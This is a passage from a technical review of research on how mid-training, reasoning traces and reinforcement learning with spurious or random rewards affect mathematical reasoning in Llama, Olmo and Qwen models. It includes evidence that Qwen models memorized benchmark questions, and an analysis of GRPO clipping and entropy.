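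Mathematical web text from MegaMath-Web-Pro led to large gains by itself, whereas FineMath brought little improvement. Replacing a tenth of the web text with short worked solutions improved results after reinforcement learning only when the team also mixed in 1% of instruction data. Long reasoning traces helped a good deal but made the training unstable, with sudden jumps in response length. The team had to change the prompt and raise the length limit in stages to stabilize it.

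The final recipe has 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical web text, followed by 20 billion tokens in one of three mixes. The table gives the percent accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model when prompted with worked examples, before any reinforcement learning.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B as released | 30.5 | 7.4 |
| 200 billion tokens added | 56.0 | 22.4 |
| Then 20 billion with long traces | 56.1 | 25.8 |
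| Then 20 billion with short solutions | 63.3 | 31.4 |
| Then 20 billion with both | 64.4 | 30.8 |

The model with long traces scored lowest of the three final versions on both tests, yet it did best after reinforcement learning and matched Qwen2.5-3B. Similarly, in a separate run, checkpoints after 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the later one gained more from it. Mid-training can therefore produce a latent ability that ordinary tests of the base model miss. Someone who saw only the scores before and after reinforcement learning might credit the gain to pretraining on the web.

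Two features of the study limit its value as evidence about traces. Most of Llama's improvement as a base model came from the 200 billion tokens, which contained few worked solutions but did include web pages that the team had cleaned up and rewritten with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The team also found that question-and-answer data helped more when its source was closer to the tests, and chose datasets for the final mixes accordingly. Some of these datasets derive from the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, so part of the gain may come from practice at the test task.

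### Reasoning data from the start of pretraining

The Llama experiments modify a finished model whose earlier training data Meta has not disclosed. *Front-Loading Reasoning* avoids this problem by pretraining four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on a trillion tokens. One model had no added reasoning data. For the other three, reasoning data made up 20% of the corpus and came from NVIDIA's large, varied dataset, from a smaller set of 1.2 million high-quality examples with long traces, or from both. The team then fine-tuned all four models on the high-quality set. The table gives average scores in percent. The second column uses different, harder tests.

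| Reasoning data in pretraining | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Small, high quality | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Doubling the fine-tuning data for the model without reasoning pretraining raised its average only to 34.0, below the weakest of the other models. The gap persisted after reinforcement learning, when the model pretrained on both datasets scored 45.2% on AIME 2024 and the one pretrained on neither scored 12.3%. The team concludes that later fine-tuning can't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. Doubling is a rather mild test of that, and the results don't show what ten times the data would have done.

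The gap also grew partly because the weaker model's scores fell. Its average on the knowledge tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro dropped from 47.1% before fine-tuning to 38.9% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the stronger model's average rose from 54.5% to 64.9%. The test procedures changed between stages, but post-training evidently did not improve the weaker model's answers on these subjects.

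Adding the high-quality examples to the varied dataset did not change the base model's average, but raised it by 4.3 points after fine-tuning. The team describes this as a latent effect that fine-tuning unlocks. A simpler possible explanation is that the model had more practice on the high-quality examples, because fine-tuning reused the same set. Fine-tuning on new examples of similar quality would distinguish the two explanations.

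### Controlled studies with very small models

Even when a model is trained from scratch on web text, nobody knows everything its training data contains. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* avoids this problem by using only generated arithmetic word problems. A program creates a chain of calculations and writes it as a story, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The models have 100 million parameters. An answer counts as correct only if every step is correct.

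The team pretrained a model on problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on these familiar problems made single answers more reliable, but it did not increase the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, did increase that share, even on problems with 15 to 20 operations that the base model almost never solved. So reinforcement learning can add ability beyond what repeated sampling from the base model would find, if it starts from problems the model can occasionally solve.

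In another experiment, the team varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of a second kind of story, always in its simplest two-operation form. When the share was 0% or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skill to the new stories. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. This supports the view that reinforcement learning depends on some relevant earlier training, which can be much simpler than the final task. But 1% of this corpus was 100 million tokens. Olmo 3's reasoning traces make up 8.3% of its mid-training data and only about 0.14% of all its training text, and the toy experiment doesn't show which of these shares is relevant.

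Mid-training also helped when total compute was fixed. The team divided the compute between mid-training on written solutions with 11 to 14 operations and reinforcement learning on problems of the same length. Using most of it for mid-training and a little for reinforcement learning gave the most reliable single answers at that length. On the longest problems, a smaller amount of mid-training followed by heavy reinforcement learning did best, beating reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

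These studies don't separate a model's knowledge of facts from its ability to combine them. Huang and colleagues separate the two with an artificial world of 64 entities and 8 relations, in which each fact states that a relation leads from one entity to another. Every fact appears by itself in training, but only some appear inside reasoning traces, which follow several relations in a row. The test chains require facts that the model has seen on their own but never in a trace.

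A one-layer model did better on these chains when trained on a mixture than when trained on single facts or traces alone. The same was true of a version in English, about relationships between 32 people. Traces thus taught something about combining facts that carried over to facts outside them, while single statements supplied the facts themselves. For a simplified linear model, the team derived the best weight β for single facts in the training objective, when chains have L steps and a fraction q of the facts never appears in traces:

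β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L(1 − q)

With q = 0.3, the best weight is about 0.54 for two-step chains and 0.60 for four-step chains. Longer chains need more single facts because each trace uses more of the budget.

The team also pretrained a 150-million-parameter model on mixtures of mathematical web text and worked solutions. The model predicted GSM8K's reference solutions best when worked solutions made up 20% of the mixture, with a loss of 1.608 per token, compared with 1.785 for web text alone and 7.513 for worked solutions alone. The run on worked solutions alone overfit because it repeated the same 277 million tokens about 36 times. Introducing the worked solutions later in training never helped.

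This evidence supports the idea that traces can give a model a skill it lacked. It doesn't show that fine-tuning would later elicit that skill, because the team did no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning after pretraining. The mathematics result measures how well the model predicts written solutions, not whether it can solve problems. The worked solutions came from OpenMathInstruct-2, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe as derived from datasets such as GSM8K and MATH, so the lower loss may partly reflect familiarity with that kind of solution. Results from a one-layer model also don't show how much of such a skill a large model would pick up from a trillion ordinary sentences.

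### Elicited later or conferred earlier?

Suppose a base model has trained on millions of reasoning traces, and fine-tuning on a thousand more examples then raises its AIME score by 30 points. The fine-tuning may have only elicited an ability the base model already had, and the base model may have gained that ability from supervised data in mid-training rather than from predicting ordinary text. These can both be true, because the first is about what fine-tuning changed and the second is about how the base model acquired the ability.

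The case for elicitation is now very strong for models like Olmo 3, because two tokens at the start of a response carry almost no information about mathematics, and Wang, Dravid and colleagues did not change any weights. The case is weaker for some other base models. Llama-3.2-3B rarely backtracked before priming, and its later success at Countdown depended on what the thousand traces demonstrated, so it learned the habit at least partly from them. The same thousand traces could therefore elicit a habit in one model and teach it to another, and a rise in score would not distinguish the two.

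The "chicken" experiment on Olmo 3 shows that mid-training data determined which word set off the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the traces created the ability to reason. Opening with "Okay" already improved accuracy before mid-training, and it kept its effect when the team removed the word from the mid-training data. Something in the first stage of pretraining had apparently linked "Okay" to useful working. Vergara-Browne and colleagues similarly needed only a tiny program to get a good GSM8K score from an Olmo checkpoint that had not yet gone through mid-training. For grade-school arithmetic, at least, the traces seem to have added to an existing ability.

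The claim that ordinary text produced the capability is much weaker for long, self-correcting work on competition problems. Training on reasoning traces makes this style likely, the style appears to be rare in mathematical web text, and models without it gain less from the same reinforcement learning. Wang, Dravid and colleagues also found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, which fits the view that traces confer the habit, although Llama differs from Olmo in many other ways. Microsoft's model learned to reason without traces, but this took thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. When a few hundred examples achieve something similar in a base model with traces in its mid-training data, those traces are the more likely source of the habit, and the result does not support the claim that it came from ordinary text.

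## Qwen models trained on random and wrong rewards

In the experiments with "Okay" and other openings, researchers got better answers from base models without changing any weights. Other researchers changed the weights, training Qwen models by reinforcement learning with spurious rewards. These rewards have little, no or even a negative relation to correctness, yet MATH-500 scores rose by 20 points or more. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so whatever produced these gains was probably in the models beforehand. One team found that the models already tended to work through problems in code, and another found that they had memorized test questions.

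### Rewards with less and less information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public set of mathematics problems. In each round the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 problems, and each answer received a reward of 1 or 0. The runs differed mainly in the rule for assigning the reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and the table shows its gain in percentage points after training.

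| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | it matches the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the starting model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| One example | it matches the correct answer to the only training problem | 26.0 |
| Wrong answers | it matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it has something in the answer box | 13.8 |

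For the wrong-answer reward, the team took the model's majority-vote answers, kept only the problems where that answer was wrong, and used the wrong answers as labels. They suggest two reasons this still helped. Many of the labels were close to the correct answer, so the reward mostly went to sound reasoning, and a model can match a label only if it finishes its response and gives an answer.

Neither reason applies to the random reward. Shao and colleagues varied the probability of a reward from 0.001 to 0.7, and each setting eventually added 15 to 20 points, while a probability of zero changed nothing. They attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far an update can shift the model and tends to reinforce what the model already does often.

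The sizes of these gains are less certain than the decimals suggest. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, listed figures from an earlier draft in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a May 2025 post in the newsletter Interconnects. In those figures, the random reward added 15.8 points and the format reward 19.8, so their ranking reversed between drafts.

Shao and colleagues repeated the main runs on nine other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved clearly with wrong labels, though less reliably with random rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models almost never gained from spurious rewards, and some got worse. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% on MATH-500 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 36.8%, so both had plenty of room to improve. OLMo improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers.

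The same team also tried Wang and colleagues' one-example training on all ten models. It worked on the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the others. The team left out the entropy term and used the same training problem for every model, so this wasn't an exact replication. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500 in this setup, compared with 71.2% for the checkpoint that Wang and colleagues released. Even so, the result adds to the evidence that one-example gains of 30 points or more are specific to Qwen.

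The results on AIME suggest that the gains don't carry over well to new problems. On the 2024 contest, random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, and true answers added 15.3. On the 2025 contest, written after the release of all the models in the study, rewards other than true answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Ten points on either contest is only three problems. Shao and colleagues suspect that the 2025 questions are less similar to what Qwen learned in pretraining, but leaked 2024 questions would produce the same pattern.

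### Solving problems in code that nobody runs

Shao and colleagues looked for behavior that distinguished Qwen2.5-Math-7B from other models. One MATH-500 question asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The model wrote a short Python program, then a line of output, 10.816653826391969, and then the exact answer, 3√13. It had no Python interpreter, so it had written the output itself, correct to the last digit. The team calls this code reasoning.

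Before training, 65.0% of the model's MATH-500 answers included Python. With most rewards, the share rose to about 90% within 15 steps, and with random rewards it rose more slowly to 95.6%. Training on true answers also increased the share at first, but it later fell as the model became better at working in ordinary language.

The next table compares several models before training. The last two columns show MATH-500 accuracy, first without intervention and then when the team forced every response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." All figures are percentages.

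| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Overall | Forced to use Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | – | 36.8 | 36.8 | 15.2 |

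(Shao and colleagues give two figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without code, 28.0% and 35.0%. Only the first is consistent with the overall score.)

The difference between answers with and without code doesn't prove that code helps, since a model might use code mainly on problems that suit it. The forced opening is better evidence, and it raised both Math models' scores but lowered those of the other models in the table. In another run, the team rewarded any answer that included the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was using code in more than 99% of its answers, and both Math models gained at least as much as they had from the forced opening.

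Switching between words and code accounts for much of the improvement. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's net gain came from questions it answered in words before training and with code afterwards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code badly, and 93.9% of its gain came from questions on which it stopped using code. Training moved each model towards the style that already worked better for it.

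Code reasoning can't fully explain the gains, though. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to answers without Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved. But under the same restriction, the wrong-answer reward still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before, although the gains on harder tests shrank. Rewarding answers only for avoiding heavy repetition also helped the Math models. The researchers therefore present code reasoning as a case study of what training can amplify.

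*Spurious Rewards* also reports a large improvement without any training. Putting a passage of "lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text, in front of each question raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 49.4% to 68.8%, higher than any of the sensible prompts tested. Better formatting probably explains little of this, because another prompt produced more readable answers but a score of only 61.6%. Other filler texts did not always help, so finding this one may have been luck. Still, the filler conveys no more mathematics than random rewards do, and it produced most of the gain that came from training on them.

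### Where the code habit may have come from

Shao and colleagues conjecture that Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw many mathematics solutions with code during pretraining. They tested how closely its habit of writing code depends on the wording of a question. Given a MATH-500 question that asks for the base-six equivalent of 999, the model wrote a conversion program and gave its output as 4323 instead of 4343. When they replaced 999 with 1000, 998 and 100, the model wrote nearly the same program each time and got all three right. When they retold the problem as a story about counting objects with only the digits 0 to 5, the model stopped using code and solved two of the three versions they printed.

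A model reciting a stored answer should do best on the original question, but this model did worst on it. It evidently had a method for this kind of problem that still worked when the numbers changed. The model shifted away from code when the problem was retold, which suggests that familiar phrasing triggered the method. These are only a few printed examples, so they show that such a method exists but not how often the model relies on it.

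Lambert suggests in a post that Alibaba may have trained the model on questions with the same wording as MATH questions but different numbers. He calls this practically the same as training on the test, but concedes that nobody can be sure without the training data. If so, this is soft contamination combined with worked solutions. The resulting skill would be more general than recall, but the origin claim would fail because the skill would not have come from ordinary text.

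### How the conclusion changed between versions

Shao and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that RLVR "must somehow be surfacing useful reasoning representations learned during pretraining", but left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of the February 2026 revision begins its explanation with the clipping rule, and Shao and colleagues now warn that large gains on Qwen can come from random rewards that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". In a plain-language summary for the 2026 ICML conference, they add that a habit that happens to accompany right answers can raise scores without any new reasoning skill.

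The revision mostly changes the emphasis. The first version already described the clipping mechanism in detail, and both abstracts open with the claim that RLVR can elicit strong mathematical reasoning. The two conclusions are also compatible, because a model can gain 20 points by using an existing strategy more often without becoming more capable. But a reader of the first abstract could easily take such a gain as evidence of impressive latent reasoning, and the revision makes that less likely.

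The ICML summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers routinely run a spurious reward as a control. Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by only 7.7 points more than rewarding answers at random. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' one-example training raised the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model's score by 7.4 points more than a format reward did. On both models, most of the gain required no information about which answers were right.

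### Finishing test questions from their opening words

Neither abstract mentions leaked test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that these are the main cause of the gains. They first replicated the effect. Random and wrong-answer rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score but barely changed or lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Like Liu and colleagues, they found that the untrained Qwen model did much better without a chat template, scoring 72.2%, which accounts for some of the apparent gain.

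They then set up two hypotheses. Either Qwen had seen the test questions in pretraining and spurious rewards cued it to recall the answers, or it was simply so good at mathematics that even noisy training helped. To look for leaked questions, they used a partial-prompt test:

1. Cut off each test question after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length.
2. Give the model the opening without a chat template, and always take its most likely next token.
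3. Check whether it reproduces the missing part of the question exactly.
4. Check whether the continuation also contains the right final answer.

The table shows the percentage of questions for which each of three base models reproduced the rest of the question exactly after seeing the first 60%. AMC is a set of American high-school contest problems, Minerva Math is a public test from 2022, and the version of LiveMathBench used here dates from May 2025.

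| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 43.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 48.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2024 and 2025 AIME contests are useful to compare because they have the same format and similar difficulty. Given 80% of each question's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17 of the 30 questions from 2024 and Llama completed four. For 2025, they completed five and three, so a few endings are easy to guess. Minerva Math had been public for years before Qwen2.5, but the Qwen models could hardly complete any of its questions, so a test's age alone doesn't show whether a model has memorized it.

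One of the printed examples comes from AIME 2024. The prompt asked for the number of triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) and broke off just before the conditions that they must meet. Qwen2.5-Math-7B supplied the contest's own conditions:

a + b + c = 300 and a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000

Neither number can be inferred from the opening words. The model then proposed a Python search through the possible values, wrote 601 as the program's output, and gave that as its answer, which is correct. The search would have to check about 45,000 triples, and the model had no interpreter, so it is very unlikely to have found 601 by working through the program. It seems to have remembered the answer rather than used the code to compute it. Some of what Shao and colleagues count as code reasoning may therefore be recall.

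The model also continued from the completed question into a solution with no marker between them, which fits Liu and colleagues' conjecture about the format of Qwen's training data.

### Right answers to incomplete questions

Completing a question shows that a model was trained on its text, but not that it can give the answer. Wu and colleagues' second measure, how often the model answers correctly when given all or part of a question, is closer to what a benchmark score reflects. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 72.2% of MATH-500 questions correctly when given the full text, 53.6% when given 60% of the text, and 41.2% when given 40%.

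Wu and colleagues compare Qwen's 53.6% with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, which exaggerates the contrast because the Llama base model scored only 1.6% on complete questions in this setup. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairer comparison. It scored 43.6% on complete questions and 15.0% on 60% of the text, which suggests that a model can answer some truncated questions by inference or luck. Even so, Qwen kept about three-quarters of its accuracy with 60% of the text, compared with only about a third for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

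The AIME sets are small, but the results for the two years differ sharply. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved four of the 30 problems from 2024 when it saw the whole question, and also four when it saw only the first 80%, 60% or 40% of the text. On the 2025 problems, it solved five from the full text, one from 80%, and none from 60% or 40%. Accuracy averaged over 16 sampled answers per problem shows a similar difference. Removing the last 60% of each question lowered accuracy from 18.3% to 14.2% on AIME 2024 and from 6.9% to zero on AIME 2025.

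LiveMathBench is less informative on this measure because it was too hard for truncation to make much difference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 7.0% of the complete questions. With 60% of the text, it scored 2.0% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.0%. Qwen could not complete the text of any truncated question, which is better evidence that the questions were new to it.

These results are strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training data included many MATH-500 questions, probably with their solutions. Wu and colleagues suppose that the source was public web pages, such as GitHub repositories that store benchmark problems with their official solutions, but they couldn't check this without access to the corpus. The tests can't show whether Alibaba included the problems knowingly.

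### A test made of new arithmetic

To find out whether spurious rewards work without leaked questions, Wu and colleagues needed problems that Qwen could not have seen. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions and called the resulting test RandomCalculation. The program starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It then joins shorter expressions with randomly chosen operations until the result takes between 1 and 20 steps to work out. One five-step example is

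45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81² ≈ 8586.0004

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of one length and tested it on another 300 of the same length, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. The usual reward of 1 or 0 did not work well because the answers have long decimals and the model almost never matched them exactly. The team therefore used a graded reward. For a model's answer a and the correct answer b, it is

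r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The second term penalizes the absolute error and the third the relative error. An answer of 8500 to the example above is off by 86, so it loses the full half point for absolute error but only about 0.005 for relative error, and earns roughly 0.495.

With this reward, Qwen's average rose steadily and passed the untrained model's best-of-16 score, so reinforcement learning had apparently done more than make the model's best existing answers more common. Random and wrong-answer rewards gave unstable results, with at most marginal gains that shrank as the problems grew from five steps to ten. Wu and colleagues attribute those gains to format learning. An inverted reward, which paid more for worse answers, quickly ruined performance.

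As further evidence for recall, the team compared the model's responses before and after training, using a 0-to-1 measure of shared word sequences. After training with random rewards, the similarity was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on RandomCalculation. They took the higher similarity on MATH-500 as a sign that the model was retrieving memorized text.

Wu and colleagues conclude that their results rule out strong mathematical ability as the explanation and imply contamination. They kept this attribution in the conference version published in March 2026.

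### Does the arithmetic result point to leaked questions?

The partial-prompt results are convincing evidence of a leak, but the RandomCalculation results are much weaker evidence that the leak caused the gains. Wu and colleagues test contamination against general mathematical strength, while Shao and colleagues had proposed a third explanation, a useful solving habit learned in pretraining. That habit could easily fail to help on RandomCalculation. Competition problems require the solver to turn a description into equations or a procedure, and writing a program is one way to do this. A RandomCalculation problem is already an expression, so rewriting it in Python without an interpreter leaves all the arithmetic to do. If random rewards only make such habits more frequent, we would expect little gain on this test even if no benchmark question had leaked.

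The two sets of experiments also score answers differently. MATH-500 answers are marked right or wrong, while the RandomCalculation curves show average graded reward, which can rise because wrong answers get closer to the right ones. Graded reward also gives a model more information about each answer than a right-or-wrong reward does, which partly explains the advantage of correct rewards.

Another possible explanation for the similarity scores is that the model has a settled way of solving competition problems. Such a model would change its wording little during training, whether or not it had seen those particular problems.

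A better test would use problems of the original kind, written after the model's release. AIME 2025 comes close, and Shao and colleagues found that most of the gain from spurious rewards disappeared on it, which favors Wu and colleagues' explanation. But the contest is short, and its problems may have been too hard to reveal a modest improvement in the model's working habits.

Another approach would be to divide MATH-500 into questions that the model can complete from a partial prompt and questions that it can't. If random rewards raised accuracy equally on both groups, recall could not be the main cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), a later study of the model's internal layers, treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes the explanation under dispute. Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that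 spurious rewards can also help where there is no contamination.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 questions when given 60% of their text. That is more than recall would need to explain the 21.4 points gained from random rewards, or the gain from training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one example. Alibaba pretrained the 1.5B model on the same corpus, although a smaller model probably memorized less of it. The leak was therefore large enough for recall to account for either gain in full. Nobody has shown that recall explains all of either gain, and the results with code and altered numbers suggest that it explains only part.

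### Leaked questions and real skill together

Wu and colleagues' own data show that Qwen has mathematical ability beyond the questions it memorized. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 6.9% without a template on AIME 2025, which it could not have memorized, compared with 0.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On LiveMathBench, the averages were 9.5% and 3.3%. Qwen also learned more from correct rewards on RandomCalculation, where Llama never passed its best-of-16 score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen is probably the stronger model but deny that this explains the gains from spurious rewards.

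A MATH-500 score of 72.2% therefore reflects an unknown mix of remembered and worked-out answers. This doesn't affect the small-set claim, but the generality claim needs support from results on newer problems.

The leak also affects LIMO and s1, two fine-tuning experiments from early 2025 that reported large gains on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Wu and colleagues did not test a model of that size, but they found that the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B completed nine of the 30 AIME 2024 questions when given 80% of the text and four when given 60%. A larger model trained on similar data would probably remember more. Recall may therefore have contributed to both gains, though it is unlikely to explain all of LIMO's, because LIMO's model also improved on the Chinese exams.

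### Qwen3 and later models

Wu and colleagues repeated the partial-prompt tests on three sizes of Qwen3, the successor to Qwen2.5. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, the base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters completed 21.8%, 32.0% and 43.6% of the questions exactly. The 14-billion-parameter model completed ten of the 30 AIME 2024 questions and none of those from AIME 2025. So the newer models had memorized many of the same tests, and the larger ones had memorized more.

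This complicates the finding that the opening "Alright," improves Qwen3-14B's MATH-500 score, because the model may have remembered many of the benchmark's questions. The matching result for Olmo 3 is easier to interpret because its developers published the training data.

The chat versions of Qwen3 appear much less contaminated. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen3-14B completed only 7.4% of the questions, compared with 43.6% for its base model. Post-training teaches a model to respond to a message instead of continuing it, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the memorized questions were lost. The chat model still answered 24.8% of these truncated questions correctly, against 49.6% for the base model. Testing only the chat model could miss most of the evidence of contamination.

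Wu and colleagues tested nothing newer than Qwen3, so their findings may not extend to the Qwen models of 2026. Alibaba could have filtered its later corpora more carefully. It could also have added more synthetic mathematics, which would make exact copies less important and near-copies more important. AIME 2025 and the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench were new to Qwen2.5, but they had been public for months before any 2026 model came out. Researchers would have to repeat the partial-prompt checks before using them as clean tests for those models.

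## Competing explanations of the Qwen gains

Spurious rewards may bring out Qwen models' recall of leaked questions or their habit of working in code. Neither account explains how random rewards can have this effect, since they reward good and bad answers equally often. Some researchers attribute the effect to a rule in the training algorithm that favors whatever a model already does, and others to training that makes its answers less varied. A third group thinks much of the gain comes from starting scores that were too low. Several of these explanations could be right at once, because they mostly concern different steps between the reward and the score.

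### How random rewards can change a model

GRPO gives each answer in a group an advantage A, its reward relative to the group's average. It then usually makes several updates from the same batch of answers, so after the first update the model being trained is no longer quite the model that wrote them. For each token, let ρ be the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the answer was written:

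ρ = p_new(token) / p_old(token)

GRPO maximizes the average over all tokens of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" moves ρ to the nearer limit if it is outside the range. Wu and colleagues include a further term that penalizes drift from a reference model, which Shao and colleagues leave out. When A is positive, training raises the token's probability but stops once ρ passes 1 + ε. When A is negative, training lowers the probability but stops once ρ falls below 1 − ε.

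With random rewards, A is unrelated to the answer and averages zero. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes would therefore cancel on average. Shao and colleagues work out what clipping changes. Let μ be the average upward push, meaning the chance that A is positive times its mean when positive, and let ∇ρ be the change in weights that raises ρ. The average update is then

- zero while ρ is between the limits, because both pushes apply
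- −μ∇ρ when ρ is above 1 + ε, because only the downward pushes remain
- +μ∇ρ when ρ is below 1 − ε, because only the upward pushes remain.

Clipping thus returns a token's probability to its range after it has moved outside. But the range is proportional to the token's old probability, so clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. The table shows the limits for ε = 0.2, the value Shao and colleagues used.

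| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

A token with a probability above about 0.83 can never reach its upper limit, because that limit exceeds 1. Only the lower limit can affect it, and that limit pushes its probability up. A token at 0.5 can cross either limit, so clipping holds it between 0.4 and 0.6 within each batch. A token at 0.02 reaches its upper limit after rising by less than half a percentage point. Shao and colleagues argue that, over many batches, this asymmetry concentrates probability on what the model already tends to write. An Interconnects post traces the idea to DAPO, an earlier training system whose developers raised the upper limit after finding that it kept unlikely tokens from gaining probability.

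On this account, random rewards help only models whose common habits happen to work well, as writing code does for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

To test this account, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways: deleting it from the program, or changing either of two batch sizes so that each batch gave only one update and ρ stayed at 1. Accuracy, average token probability and the use of code all rose with clipping, but accuracy did not improve on average without it. However, when the clipping step was deleted, results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs reached high scores. The runs with one update per batch were steadier, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to change.

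In a 2025 research note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on the same Qwen model. With random rewards, the model's accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, which follow an unbiased estimate of the direction that improves the reward. Accuracy changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, which both use clipping, but GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another. In the researchers' toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while a plain policy-gradient method did not.

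The toy problem has no test questions to remember and no code to write, so the bias it reveals must come from the algorithm. The dependence on the seed is harder to explain by a steady bias, and suggests that some of the 21.4-point gain Shao and colleagues report for random rewards was luck.

### Is clipping strong enough?

Chen and colleagues reject clipping as the source of the gains. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. For a clipping rate of 0.1% and settings like those of Shao and colleagues, they derive that the unclipped part of the objective is typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

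The bound compares sizes but not directions, which weakens the conclusion. With random rewards, the unclipped part pushes in a different direction each time, so its effects largely cancel over a long run, while a steady push accumulates. A correction 17 times smaller that always pointed the same way would match the random drift after about 17², or roughly 300, updates, and these runs last for hundreds of steps. The real correction is surely less consistent than that, so the calculation doesn't show that clipping is strong enough either.

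Their experiments are a more serious challenge. In repeated runs on the same model and training problems, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, nearly the reverse of what Shao and colleagues found. The two teams used different prompts, and both saw large differences between runs, so neither result is stable enough to settle the role of clipping.

### Less varied answers

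Chen and colleagues do find that clipping affects entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are. For a choice among tokens with probabilities pᵢ, it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

so a model that always picks the same token has an entropy of zero. In their runs, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effects of the two limits. For random rewards, their result for one update has roughly the form

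change in H ≈ k · [ a·(S_low − H) − b·(S_high − H) ]

Here a is the chance that a sampled token is below the lower limit, and b is the chance that it is above the upper one. S_low and S_high are the averages of −log p for those tokens, so they are high when the tokens are rare, and k is a positive constant. In a pretrained model, a few likely tokens have most of the probability, and the clipped tokens tend to be rarer than average. Both differences are then positive, so the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it. This agrees with the derivation by Shao and colleagues, in which the lower limit keeps tokens from disappearing and the upper limit restricts how much probability unlikely tokens can gain.

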